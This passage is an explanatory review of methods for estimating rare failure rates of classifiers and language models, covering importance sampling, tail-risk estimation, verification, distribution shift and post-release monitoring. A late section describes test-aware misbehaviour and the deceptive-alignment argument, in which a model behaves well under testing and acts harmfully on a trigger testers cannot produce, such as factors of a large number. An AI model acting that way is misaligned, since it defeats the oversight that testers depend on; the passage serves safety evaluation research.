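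With 1,000 replies per request, most of the estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Across their experiments, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful. By the rule of three, the probability of a harmful reply to such a request is probably below three in 10,000, and testers most need the method for failures this rare. Some of its estimates were as low as five in a trillion, too low to check with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

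In the same study, Angell and colleagues had another language model rewrite each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the rewrite most likely to produce one. Even very precise estimates may therefore be of little help if the tested prompts differ from those users send.

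Angell and colleagues also used estimates for some requests to predict the worst risk among others. Let F(t) be the share of requests with a harmful-reply probability of at most t. The chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n.

If one request in 1,000 exceeds t, for example, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests exceeds it is 63%. The researchers estimated F from 30% of the rewritten requests and predicted the worst risk among the remaining 70% well. Predicting the worst risk among requests from real users would be harder, because the researchers divided the rewritten requests at random. Both parts therefore came from the same distribution and could include rewrites of the same request.

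Liu and colleagues use a method called weighted ensemble sampling, which doesn't need a steered model. It starts many replies to the same prompt and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it uses the model's internal activations to estimate how likely each partial reply is to end in the failure, and groups the replies by that estimate. It then makes more copies of the replies that seem likelier to fail and continues fewer of the rest, adjusting their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

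Suppose there are 100 partial replies, each with a weight of 1%, and two look likely to become harmful. The program might make 50 copies of these two, each with a weight of 0.04%, and draw 50 from the other 98, each with a weight of 1.96%. If five of the 50 promising copies become harmful, they add 5 × 0.04% = 0.2% to the estimate.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the program groups the replies. Bad grouping makes the estimate less precise, so it could still be zero in most runs and far too high in a few. With this method, a tester who changes the definition of a failure can reuse the same replies, whereas a model steered towards the old definition may rarely produce the new failure. Both methods need access to the model's internals and depend on a grader to recognise harmful replies.

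### Estimates without a failing input

Importance sampling gives an estimate above zero only if it finds at least one failure, which may be impossible. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs a scrambled 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but we can easily estimate the code's probability as 1 in 2^256 by treating the output as random.

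Wu and Hilton work at the Alignment Research Center, which studies risks from advanced AI. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed doing something similar for catastrophic behaviour. Let M be an AI system and C a detector that outputs 1 if the system's action would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x from D,

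where D is a formally specified distribution of inputs, without having to find an x that causes a catastrophe.

The proposal illustrates the idea with a detector that reacts only when an action is extreme in 20 ways at once. If a different feature of M causes each of the 20, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the estimated probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, assuming the features are independent. That assumption causes an error even for a simple logical formula with three conditions, each of which holds for 7/8 of all possible inputs. Assuming independence gives a 67% probability that all three hold, while the true probability is 62.5%. For 20 features that tend to occur together, the error could be enormous.

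The simplest method in the proposal represents the numbers inside the network by normal distributions:

1. Join M and C into one network and describe the inputs by their averages and covariances, which measure how they vary together.
2. At each layer, calculate the averages and covariances of the outputs, then treat the outputs as normally distributed.
3. At the last layer, calculate the probability that the output is 1.

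The second step is an approximation. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. If its inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0, half of its outputs will be zero and none will be negative, but the method describes these outputs with a normal distribution, which includes negative values.

This may hardly affect typical outputs but can badly distort the estimate for rare ones. Suppose C reacts when a score exceeds 4.75, and the method models the score as normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimated probability that C reacts is then one in a million. If the standard deviation were 3 for one input in 10,000 and 1 for the rest, the overall standard deviation would still be almost exactly 1, but the true probability would be nearly seven in a million.

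The centre also explains two more fundamental flaws. The first is that describing one layer at a time discards information about how the network calculated its numbers. For example, a network's first layer might calculate a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer might calculate the same function again and output 1 if the answers match. They always match, so the output is always 1. The method can't detect that the two calculations are the same, so it treats the answers as two independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% probability that they match.

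The other flaw would remain even if the method described all the layers together. If the method allows combinations of activations that no input can produce, it may predict failures in a network that checks its own calculations for consistency, even though the real network would always pass those checks. But if it allows only combinations that some input can produce, it can't express reasonable uncertainty. Suppose a function has a 50% chance of failing on exactly one of N inputs and a 50% chance of never failing, and it is computationally hard to tell which. A sensible estimate of its failure rate is 1/(2N). A method limited to possible activations can give an estimate above zero only if a failing input exists, and it can't determine whether one does. The centre suggests that a better method might track averages and covariances without requiring that any actual distribution have them.

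At the time, the centre reported that its methods had not done better than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on transformers with one, two or four layers. They generated inputs in eight styles, such as Python code or Spanish words, by choosing each token independently, and estimated how often the model would predict a particular next token. They knew the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, from running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs in each style. They allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

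Two of their methods used importance sampling, changing the input tokens to make the target token more likely. A third, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), split the activations near the end of the network into two uncorrelated parts. It treated these parts as independent and combined the first part from each input with the second part from every other. This can turn 65,000 examples into about 4.3 billion. The importance-sampling methods did best, followed by QLD, which did much better than a simple normal distribution.

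*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu (2026), casts doubt on this ranking. Wu and Hilton's measure of error was undefined when an estimate was zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester who needs these methods won't have. Parulekar and Liu used the same models and input styles without this adjustment. They found that the importance-sampling methods often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate. Estimates of zero are more dangerous than overestimates because they look like evidence of safety.

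Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with many simulated sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, and varies them slightly to make more. If 10% pass each of nine stages, the estimated probability is 0.1^9, or one in a billion. The estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered, and QLD still did better when the measure of error heavily penalised underestimates. The new method draws its activations from a fitted distribution, so its estimates can be wrong when real activations are distributed differently. The researchers traced some of its worst underestimates to this mismatch.

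The centre has since beaten random sampling, though in a much simpler setting. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs, a basic kind of neural network, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. They extended the layer-by-layer method with higher-order cumulants, which measure how a distribution differs from a normal one. In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, their best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

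The advantage was particularly large for rare events. With about as much computation as sampling 5,695 inputs, the method estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a typical error of under 30%. Direct sampling would usually have found no examples. (The comparison counts arithmetic operations. The current program spends most of its running time on other overheads.)

These results don't yet extend to trained networks, whose weights are far from random. Wu and colleagues think a method for trained networks would probably need information about how training selected the weights. They also leave open how to handle inputs that a tester can sample but not describe mathematically, which include almost all real data. Wu and Hilton had suggested using a generative model to define more realistic inputs. If a GAN were joined to the classifier, the combined network would take the GAN's random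 codes as input, and these usually follow a normal distribution. But the result would still be an estimate of R_Q(f), and the testers might be unable to produce the inputs that matter most.

### Proofs about ranges of generated images

A tester can also join a generator to a classifier, making a single network that takes a code as input and outputs the classifier's answer. A program called a verifier then calculates limits on this output for a whole set of codes at once. If the limits show that the answer stays the same, this is proved for every image the generator makes from those codes, including codes nobody has tried.

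The simplest verifier tracks a lower and an upper limit for each number in the network. If z lies between 0 and 1, then 2z − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and ReLU changes that range to 0 to 1. The limits are always valid but can be much too wide. For example, z − z is always 0, but the verifier gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two values of z as unrelated. A property may therefore be true even if the verifier fails to prove it.

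Verifying a classifier on generated images is particularly difficult because a simple range that includes two images will also include many meaningless ones. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*, by Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021), presents GenProve, a verifier designed for this problem. Three of the same researchers described a similar verifier, ApproxLine, in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020).

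One of their examples concerns a classifier that decides whether a person is bald. A network converts a photograph of a face and its mirror image into two codes, and the codes on the straight line between them produce views of the head at intermediate angles. The goal is to prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every view generated from this line. A verifier that used the simplest range containing both photographs would also have to cover their average, which is a blur of two overlapping faces.

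ApproxLine follows the line through the network instead. Each ReLU layer can bend the line into more pieces, so the number of pieces may grow exponentially. To limit this, the program replaces groups of short, neighbouring pieces with boxes that contain them. The boxes may include some meaningless images, but far fewer than a single range would.

ApproxLine also records what share of the original line each piece or box represents, so it can prove limits on probabilities. In one example, a box representing 60% of the line lies entirely on the correct side of the classifier's boundary, while the remaining piece lies partly on the wrong side. The classifier is therefore right for at least 60% of the line. This limit is certain, whereas random sampling gives only a confidence interval. The method worked on networks with nearly 100,000 neurons.

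Such a proof covers only one line between two codes. For the face classifier, it applies to one person's head turning in the way the generator depicts. The probability assumes that every point on the line is equally likely, which may not match how often people face a camera at each angle. The proof also shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same, so someone still has to check that the answer is correct. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) extends the approach to more kinds of visible changes, each represented as a direction among the generator's codes.

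The same construction can apply to a controller that uses a camera. Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a runway, and a GAN generates the camera's view from the aircraft's position and a random code. Joining the two gives a network that turns a position and a code into a steering command. A verifier can calculate limits on the command for a range of positions and codes. One might then combine these limits with equations for the aircraft's motion to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway. However, if the GAN learned from pictures of a dry runway, the proof would not apply when the runway was wet.

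### GREAT Score

*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024) measures how well classifiers resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a mistake. It averages over everything a generator produces, whereas ApproxLine examines one line of codes. Each image has a smallest change that would alter the classifier's answer, counted as zero if the answer is already wrong. Li and colleagues define a classifier's true global robustness as the average size of this change over the real data distribution. Because nobody knows that distribution, they substitute the output of a GAN or diffusion model.

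They estimate robustness without attacking the classifier. If a generated image has the requested class c, its score is

√(π/2) × (confidence in c − highest confidence in any other class),

or zero if the difference is negative. For example, if the classifier gives the correct class a confidence of 0.90 and the next class 0.05, the score is about 1.07. This is a distance between images when each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. GREAT Score is the average over many generated images.

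According to a theorem in the paper, a tester needs about 32,000 images to estimate this average to within 0.1 of its value over all the generator's images, with 95% confidence. This margin covers only sampling error.

Li and colleagues compared the score with RobustBench, a public ranking based on a strong set of attacks called AutoAttack. For 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers and five ImageNet classifiers, the two rankings were very similar, and on CIFAR-10 the score needed up to 2,000 times less computation. The score needs only the classifier's confidence values, so the team could use it on commercial face-recognition services without seeing their code.

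The paper's main theorem makes a stronger claim, that the average score is a certified lower bound on true global robustness with respect to the generator, for any classifier whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. But a classifier that always reports a confidence of 1 in its chosen class and 0 in the rest would score about 1.25 on every correctly classified image, even if slightly changing a single pixel would alter its answer. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, such as a limit on how quickly the classifier's confidence can change. Without one, the agreement with RobustBench is better evidence for the score than the theorem is.

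An average is also of little use for finding rare failures. If the classifier had no robustness on one image in 1,000, its score would fall by only about 0.1%. Wrong labels lower the score more, because a correct answer scores zero when the generator produces a different class from the one requested.

### From generated images to real inputs

A proof about a generator's images limits the true error rate only if real inputs are among those images. Let V be the set of labelled images on which a valid proof shows that the classifier is right. Then

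R_P(f) ≤ Pr[(x, y) is not in V], for (x, y) from P.

This limit could easily be 100%, because real photographs may all lie off the surface formed by a generator's possible images.

A verifier can enlarge V by also proving that no change smaller than some distance d alters the classifier's answer. V then includes real images within that distance of a verified image, provided they have the same true label. But according to Mirman and colleagues, most certification research has dealt with changes too small to see. With such a small d, a real image would have to look almost identical to a generated one to be included.

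The tester has to examine real inputs to estimate what fraction of them V includes. Suppose a hospital supplies 3,000 random, unlabelled images, and all of them are within the proven distance of a verified image. By the rule of three, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of the hospital's images lie outside V, and therefore that the classifier's error rate there is below about 0.1%. This would be useful because nobody had to label the images. But showing in this way that the error rate is below one in a million would take about three million real images from that hospital, however many generated images the proof covers.

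## Why part of the gap stays open until deployment

Before release, nobody can draw labelled examples from the deployment distribution P, so developers cannot close the gap just by collecting enough of them. The existing data may fit several possible deployment distributions equally well, the release may change the inputs, and the system may behave differently in a test than in use.

### Two futures that fit the same evidence

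Suppose a website uses a classifier to find toxic comments that mislabels 1.25% of ordinary comments. After the classifier is released, a new phrase catches on and appears in 20% of comments, all of which the classifier labels "not toxic". The true error rate is 0.8 × 1.25% = 1% if people mean the phrase as a joke, since those labels are then correct, and 1% + 20% = 21% if they mean it as an insult.

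No estimate made before the release can be close to the truth in both futures. The argument has three premises:

1. The developer calculates the estimate from the evidence available before release.
2. That evidence is the same in both futures, because nobody has used the phrase yet.
3. The error rates in the two futures are 20 percentage points apart.

The first two premises imply that the developer reports the same number in both futures. The distances from that number to 1% and to 21% add up to at least 20 points, so at least one of them is 10 points or more. The most cautious estimate is 11%, which is wrong by 10 points in either future.

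If the evidence differs between the futures, the limit weakens in proportion. Let t be the TV distance between the distributions of evidence the developer would see in the two futures. The estimate's average error is then at least 10 × (1 − t) points in at least one future. With t = 0.5, that is still five points.

A generator cannot solve this problem, because its output depends on the same evidence. It could write a million comments containing the phrase, but whoever set it up would have to decide whether the comments were jokes or insults.

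Unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution would not settle the question either. A million recorded comments would show how common the phrase was, but somebody would still have to read some of them and judge what they meant. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Suppose a tester knows the source distribution exactly and knows how common every input is in deployment. The tester can work out an arbitrary classifier's deployment accuracy only if this knowledge and the tester's assumptions also determine how probable each label is for each input. Those probabilities are enough to build the best possible classifier, so estimating a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best classifier.

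Garg and colleagues use two assumptions testers often make to illustrate the problem. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but each input's label probabilities stay the same. Under label shift, some classes become more or less common, but the mix of inputs within each class stays the same. Their example uses bell curves, but a simpler one has the same structure.

Suppose that a classifier diagnoses an infection whenever a patient has a cough. In the source data, half of the patients have the infection. Of these, 90% cough, as do 30% of the others, so 60% of all patients cough and the classifier is wrong 20% of the time. At a new clinic, only 36% of patients cough. There are two explanations:

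- Under label shift, the infection is rarer at the clinic. A cough rate of 36% means that 10% of patients have it, and the classifier's error rate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%.
- Under covariate shift, coughs are rarer but mean the same as before. As in the source data, 75% of patients with a cough and 12.5% of those without one have the infection. The error rate is 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 17%.

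Both explanations fit the source data and the new clinic's cough rate perfectly. A method that gives the right answer under one will be off by 11 points under the other, no matter how many patients' data it uses.

Related results limit how well a developer can train a classifier for a new distribution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied a learner that has labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled examples from the target distribution, where the classifier will be used. They considered three assumptions: the source and target inputs are similar, some classifier in a known family does well on both distributions, and only covariate shift occurs. They proved that no learning method is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and just one of the other two assumptions.

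One of their examples uses points on a line from 0 to 1. The source points are at 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on, all labeled 0, and the target points are at 0, 0.002, 0.004 and so on, all labeled 1. The two sets are so finely interleaved that no interval contains a noticeably larger share of one than of the other. Covariate shift holds because no point has two different labels. The learner may use any classifier that outputs 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. A threshold that classifies every source point correctly misclassifies more than 99% of the target points.

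Ben-David and colleagues also examined the common practice of reweighting source examples so that they resemble the target inputs overall. They constructed pairs of tasks that look identical in the training data, but reweighting greatly improves the classifier in one task and badly harms it in the other, so one can't tell from the training data which will happen.

### Assumptions that would restore the estimate

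Testers know something about how the world changes, and the right assumption makes estimation possible again. If a tester can justify assuming covariate shift, and the source includes every kind of input that occurs in deployment, weighting each source example by its density ratio gives the correct error rate. Under label shift, weighting by class also gives the correct rate. A tester who knows only that the density ratio never exceeds C can still conclude that the deployment error rate is at most C times the source error rate. In the earlier tissue example, where air bubbles were twice as common at the new hospital, C is 2 and the limit is 2.39%.

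However, each assumption is a claim about P, and no measurement can confirm it before deployment data exist. Unlabelled inputs can sometimes refute an assumption. If 95% of patients at the new clinic had a cough, pure label shift would be impossible, because only 90% of infected patients cough. A cough rate of 36% is compatible with label shift but does not show that it occurred.

The covariate shift assumption is even harder to test. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input will hardly ever appear in both samples, so any labels are consistent with the assumption. A tester could check it only by adding a further assumption, such as that similar images have similar labels, and the interleaved points show how that can fail. Ben-David and Urner report in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions,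 the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which unlabelled target data provably help and most of the large sample can be unlabelled.

Knowledge of the subject is a better source of support. A doctor may know that the infection causes the same symptoms everywhere and that the new clinic differs mainly in how many patients have it. This knowledge would be a good reason to prefer 28% to 17%. It would also be evidence, so the second premise of the two-futures argument would be false here. Ben-David and colleagues wanted assumptions that an expert in the field could judge in this way, that mathematicians could state precisely, and that were strong enough to guarantee success. They thought very few assumptions in use at the time met all three requirements.

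Experience with earlier shifts is another source of support. Garg and colleagues developed a method called average thresholded confidence, which has no general guarantee but often works. If a classifier is right on 90% of labelled source examples, the tester finds the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed. The tester then predicts that accuracy on new data will equal the share of new inputs above that level.

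With one version of the method, predictions were off by an average of 0.8 to 7.1 percentage points on tests that included blurred photographs, drawings of familiar objects, satellite images and online comments. The average error rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points when the classes included new subgroups, as would happen if a classifier learned "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognise others.

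Garg and colleagues also tested whether experience with one kind of shift helps with another. They corrected a rival method using labelled data from shifts that involved only familiar subgroups. On one collection of animal photographs with new subgroups, the correction reduced the method's average error from 24.4 points to 13.3. Their own method had a smaller error, 10.2 points, without any such correction. A good record on past shifts is therefore some reason to trust a method if the next shift is of a similar kind, but the tester can't check in advance whether it will be. In the comment example, a classifier that was confident about the new phrase would get the same favourable forecast whether the phrase was a joke or an insult.

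### Inputs that change because of the release

Even a perfect copy of today's inputs can be a poor test if releasing the classifier changes the inputs it receives. Suppose an email provider trains a new spam filter that relies heavily on the word "prize". On a fair sample of mail sent while the old filter was running, the new filter misses 2% of spam. Once it is in use, spammers notice that their messages no longer arrive and stop using the word, and the filter starts to miss 30%.

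*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative when they influence what they are meant to predict. Its examples include fraudsters who adapt to a detection system, police patrols that deter crime where a model predicts it, and recommendations that shape what people buy.

Let R(f; g) be the error rate of classifier f on the inputs that arise while classifier g is in use. The developer wants to know R(f; f), which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk. Suppose the people who produce the inputs react to f, but can do so only once it is running. Then all the data from before the release were produced while some older system g was in use, and a test on those data estimates R(f; g). More data, or a better generator trained on them, will make that estimate more precise but will not turn it into an estimate of R(f; f). *Performative Prediction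 with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the decision-maker observes the new distribution only after deploying the model.

Developers usually respond by retraining the model on the new data, which changes the inputs again. Whether this process settles depends on how strong the reaction is. Suppose 8% of a group of borrowers would default on their loans at the normal interest rate. For each percentage point of predicted risk, the bank charges more interest, which adds 0.2 points to the default rate. A model trained on past loans predicts 8%, and 8 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6% then default. After retraining, the model predicts 9.6%, and 9.92% default. With further retraining, the predictions approach 10%, which would be accurate because 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 10.

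At that point the model is performatively stable, which means that no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the inputs, the most their distribution can move per unit change in the model's parameters. γ measures how strongly the training loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If the bank's model minimises squared error, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.2, so each round shrinks the distance to at most a fifth of what it was.

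When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, a traffic service might forecast whether a road will be jammed. If it forecasts a jam, drivers stay away and the road is clear. The service then retrains and forecasts a clear road, so drivers take that road and it jams. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example of this pattern, in which the model alternates between two extremes forever. They also prove that without any one of their assumptions, retraining can fail to converge. The guarantee doesn't cover most modern classifiers, because the loss functions of deep neural networks generally lack the required curvature.

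In a simulation based on credit records of 18,357 people, Perdomo and colleagues let applicants change three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy. The classifier settled within a few rounds of retraining when applicants reacted weakly, but did not settle when they reacted strongly. The researchers decided how applicants would react, so the simulation illustrates the theory but does not measure how real applicants behave.

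Newer work removes the limit on how strongly the inputs may react. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods converges to stability whatever the reaction. These methods update the model step by step, and their long-run average loss is no higher than that of the best single model in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) considers a system that picks one of several models at random before each prediction, and calls the mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the resulting data. The traffic service could become stable in this sense by switching at random between a forecast just above 50% and one just below. A jam would follow half of the forecasts, and no fixed forecast would do much better on those data. But the service would be no more useful to drivers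 than a coin toss, so stability does not imply a low error rate.

These methods also learn from data collected after each deployment. They help a developer adjust after release to how inputs change in response to the classifier, whereas testing before release requires predicting that change.

A tester could try to make that forecast by simulating the reaction. In the credit simulation, each applicant makes the changes whose benefit most exceeds their cost. Similarly, a program could rewrite recorded spam to get past the new filter, with a limit on the number of changes per message, and the tester could measure how often the filter fails. This is a good use of generated data, and it would have exposed the filter's reliance on "prize". However, the measured error rate depends on the limit, and nobody knows how much real spammers will change their messages until the filter is running.

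The reaction may also be too small to matter. If the inputs have low sensitivity and the new model resembles the old one, R(f; g) will be close to R(f; f). In OpenAI's study of successive chatbot versions, for example, differences between the old and new models' conversations caused less error than flaws in the test environment. Expecting the same would be risky for a product with no predecessor, or for a fraud detector, because fraudsters earn money by defeating it.

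### Systems that react to the difference between test and use

The system under test can react too, as well as the people who send the inputs. It may behave differently when the inputs look like a test, even without intending to. Odunlami and colleagues trained a network to fail only on real images, and it did so only because of its training labels.

Suppose that a language model misbehaves only in conversations that it classifies as real, and in a share h of those. Let t be the share of real conversations that it classifies as real, and s the share of test conversations that it mistakes for real ones. Then

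failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = h × (t − s).

If h is 1%, t is 90% and s is 10%, the model misbehaves in 0.9% of real conversations and 0.1% of test conversations. The difference t − s measures how well the model tells the two apart, and for any discriminator this difference cannot exceed TV(P, Q). If the model could not tell them apart at all, it would have the same failure rate in both.

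One remedy is to make tests so realistic that no system can recognise them, but testers cannot confirm that they have succeeded. Replayed conversations come close, since a detector classified them as tests about as often as it did real conversations. However, a tester's discriminators give only a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between test and deployment, and the model under test may notice differences that they miss. Even a TV of 0.1% could let the model misbehave in 1,000 of every million real conversations and never in a test.

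A system can also pass a test without recognising it, if its failures are rare enough. The Alignment Research Center notes that AI systems usually spend much more time in use than in training. If a system caused serious harm at random in one conversation in ten million, it would have about a 90% chance of getting through a million test conversations without a failure. In a billion real conversations, it would cause harm about 100 times.

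The centre's main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a system with harmful aims behaves well during training and testing so that it can cause harm later. Its argument has three steps:

1. A capable system may be able to predict that it will at some point receive a particular kind of input, which would be a good opportunity to cause harm.
2. Its testers may not know about this input, or may know about it but be unable to produce it.
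3. If the system behaves well on everything else, it will pass every test its testers can carry out.

A system could recognise an input that nobody can yet produce. One of the centre's examples is the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the system predicts someone will solve in future. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number may be beyond anyone today, but checking a proposed answer takes a single multiplication. A system could therefore act only when it received the factors, and testers unable to compute them could not run the system on them to see what it would do. The centre also mentions a system that recognises when to act from its own forecast of how society will change.

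This argument is about what could happen and offers no evidence that training produces such systems. Someone who thinks that very unlikely can reasonably give the argument little weight in an estimate. But a long series of clean tests doesn't support that view, because a harmless system and one waiting for an opportunity to cause harm would both pass.

The centre discusses several ways to weaken the argument. A deceptive system would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity, while a harmless one would almost never cause a catastrophe by accident, because catastrophic actions are complicated. Even a rough estimate of a very small failure probability could therefore separate the two. This does not work if the deceptive system waits for an input that cannot appear in the test distribution.

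Testers can also widen that distribution, for example by adding random noise to the training inputs or by having other AI systems modify them. If every possible input had some chance of appearing, so would every catastrophic one. But nearly all the inputs would then be meaningless, and the few catastrophic ones might be quite unlike those that occur in deployment.

The centre's more ambitious hope is to make estimates that use all the information the system itself has. Suppose a system causes a catastrophe whenever its input satisfies a logical formula with 100 conditions, each of which holds for 7/8 of all inputs. It may be infeasible to find out whether any input satisfies all 100. If the formula is random, a sensible estimate of the fraction of inputs that satisfy it is (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. If training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, this estimate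 would be far too low, but the training process must then have contained the information that shows the estimate is wrong.

The centre therefore wants to build the estimate as the system is trained. The estimate would start from the assumption that the system is random, and testers would update it with the same information that training uses to shape the system. If the system learned that a certain input was likely, testers would have to include that in the estimate too. This would remove the system's advantage over its testers without requiring them to predict the future perfectly.

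No such method exists for trained networks, and the centre calls it a hope. The centre also studies a closely related unsolved problem, eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what an AI system knows when its outputs may not reveal it. Even a method that fully worked would leave a gap, because the system and its testers may not know what people will send it next year.

### Staged release

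Once a system is in use, its developer can begin to collect data from P. A staged release limits the harm from unexpected failures by giving the system to a small share of users first and extending it to more users only if the results are good.

In the comment example, the developer could have people read 100 random comments from the first stage. They would find about one mistake if the phrase was a joke and about 21 if it was an insult, which is more than enough to tell which it was. No amount of data from before the release could have shown this. However, the mistakes affect real users. If the first stage covered 10,000 comments and the phrase was an insult, about 2,100 comments would be labeled wrongly.

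If the inputs react to the system, every release changes the distribution the developer is trying to measure. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a choice the developer faces each time a new example arrives: deploy an updated model, which shifts the distribution, or keep the current model and collect more data from the same distribution. The developer must deploy to reach a stable model, but deploying too eagerly may cause such large shifts that the model doesn't settle.

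A good first stage doesn't guarantee a good full release. Early users may be volunteers who are more careful or more expert than the public. Spammers have little reason to adapt to a filter that protects 1% of inboxes, so the filter may look excellent until everybody has it. A system that misbehaves only when it gets a rare opportunity would probably not get one among a few thousand users. Staged release therefore helps most with uncertainty about inputs that are already arriving, and least with failures that depend on the scale of the release.

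### Monitoring without labels

After release, unlabelled inputs are usually plentiful, but labels may be slow or expensive to get. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that predict whether an offender will reoffend, where the outcome may not be known until years later. In medicine, nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. Much of the research on monitoring is therefore about detecting falling accuracy from the inputs and the classifier's outputs.

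Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, argue that such monitoring is needed however good the generated tests are. Testing on a generated set means assuming that unusual inputs make up a fixed share of the data and that conditions stay the same, and they think these assumptions rarely hold.

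Their method estimates how often unusual inputs occur and combines this with the classifier's accuracy on ordinary and unusual inputs. Suppose a detector flags 90% of unusual images and 10% of ordinary ones. If it flags 26% of the images in a week, the true share of unusual images is (26 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 20%. If the classifier is right on 95% of ordinary images and 70% of unusual ones, its accuracy that week is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

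On five datasets that simulated deployment, the estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. This is accurate enough to notice a serious decline, but not to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 2%. The method also requires the classifier's accuracy on unusual images, which has to be measured on labelled examples. If a new kind of unusual image appears and the classifier is right on only 40% of such images, the estimated accuracy will be too high.

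Pouget and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is whether a classifier's accuracy on a user's data is worse than on the developer's test set by more than an acceptable margin. Their suitability filter works as follows:

1. For each input, it computes 12 signals from the classifier's outputs, such as the highest confidence and the gap between the two most likely classes.
2. A simple model, trained on separate labelled source data, turns the signals into a probability that the classifier is right.
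3. The filter averages these probabilities over the test set and over the user's unlabelled data, giving two estimated accuracies.
4. A statistical test starts from the assumption that accuracy has fallen by more than the margin. If the data contradict this strongly enough, the filter outputs "suitable". Otherwise it outputs "inconclusive".

A user who supplies too little data will get "inconclusive" rather than a false reassurance, which is the right default for a safety check.

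The largest evaluation consisted of nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images from different years and regions, with a margin of zero. In about 8,400 of them, the classifier's accuracy was more than three points lower on the user's data than on the test set, and the filter never approved it. A filter that always output "inconclusive" would also have approved none of these, but this one approved the classifier more than 80% of the time when its accuracy was more than three points higher on the user's data than on the test set. The filter sometimes wrongly approved classifiers whose accuracy had fallen by less than three points.

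These results are strong, but not as strong as the number of experiments suggests. The experiments were far from independent, because the researchers combined only 46 sets of user data and three trained classifiers in many ways. On sets of user data from new years or regions, the filter wrongly approved 1.8% of unsuitable cases, within the 5% limit that the researchers had set for the statistical test. On a dataset of cell images it wrongly approved 3.1%, but accuracy there varied so much between sets of data that large drops were easy to detect.

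The 5% limit is guaranteed only if the estimated probabilities are right on average for both the user's and the developer's data, or if the tester knows how far off they are. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that no guarantee is possible otherwise, citing Ben-David's impossibility theorems. The filter is designed for covariate shift and does not address label shift. If the website's users adopted the new phrase and the classifier was confident about it, the filter would give the same answer whether the phrase was a joke or an insult.

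Pouget and colleagues therefore advise developers to collect a small labelled sample from users from time to time and adjust the margin. If the filter overestimates accuracy by four points on the user's data and by one point on the test set, the estimated fall in accuracy will be three points too small. A developer who can accept a fall of five points should then allow an estimated fall of only two. This again requires labels from P, but a few hundred may be enough to check an estimate based on many thousands of inputs.

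The filter also depends on users supplying representative data and not trying to deceive it, so it doesn't cover spammers and fraudsters. It deals with average accuracy, so a rare but catastrophic failure would hardly affect its output. Like all monitoring, it describes inputs that have already arrived. A good result for September is evidence about October only if October's inputs resemble September's, which is again an assumption about a distribution nobody has sampled yet.

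### Uncertain in advance, but not uninformative

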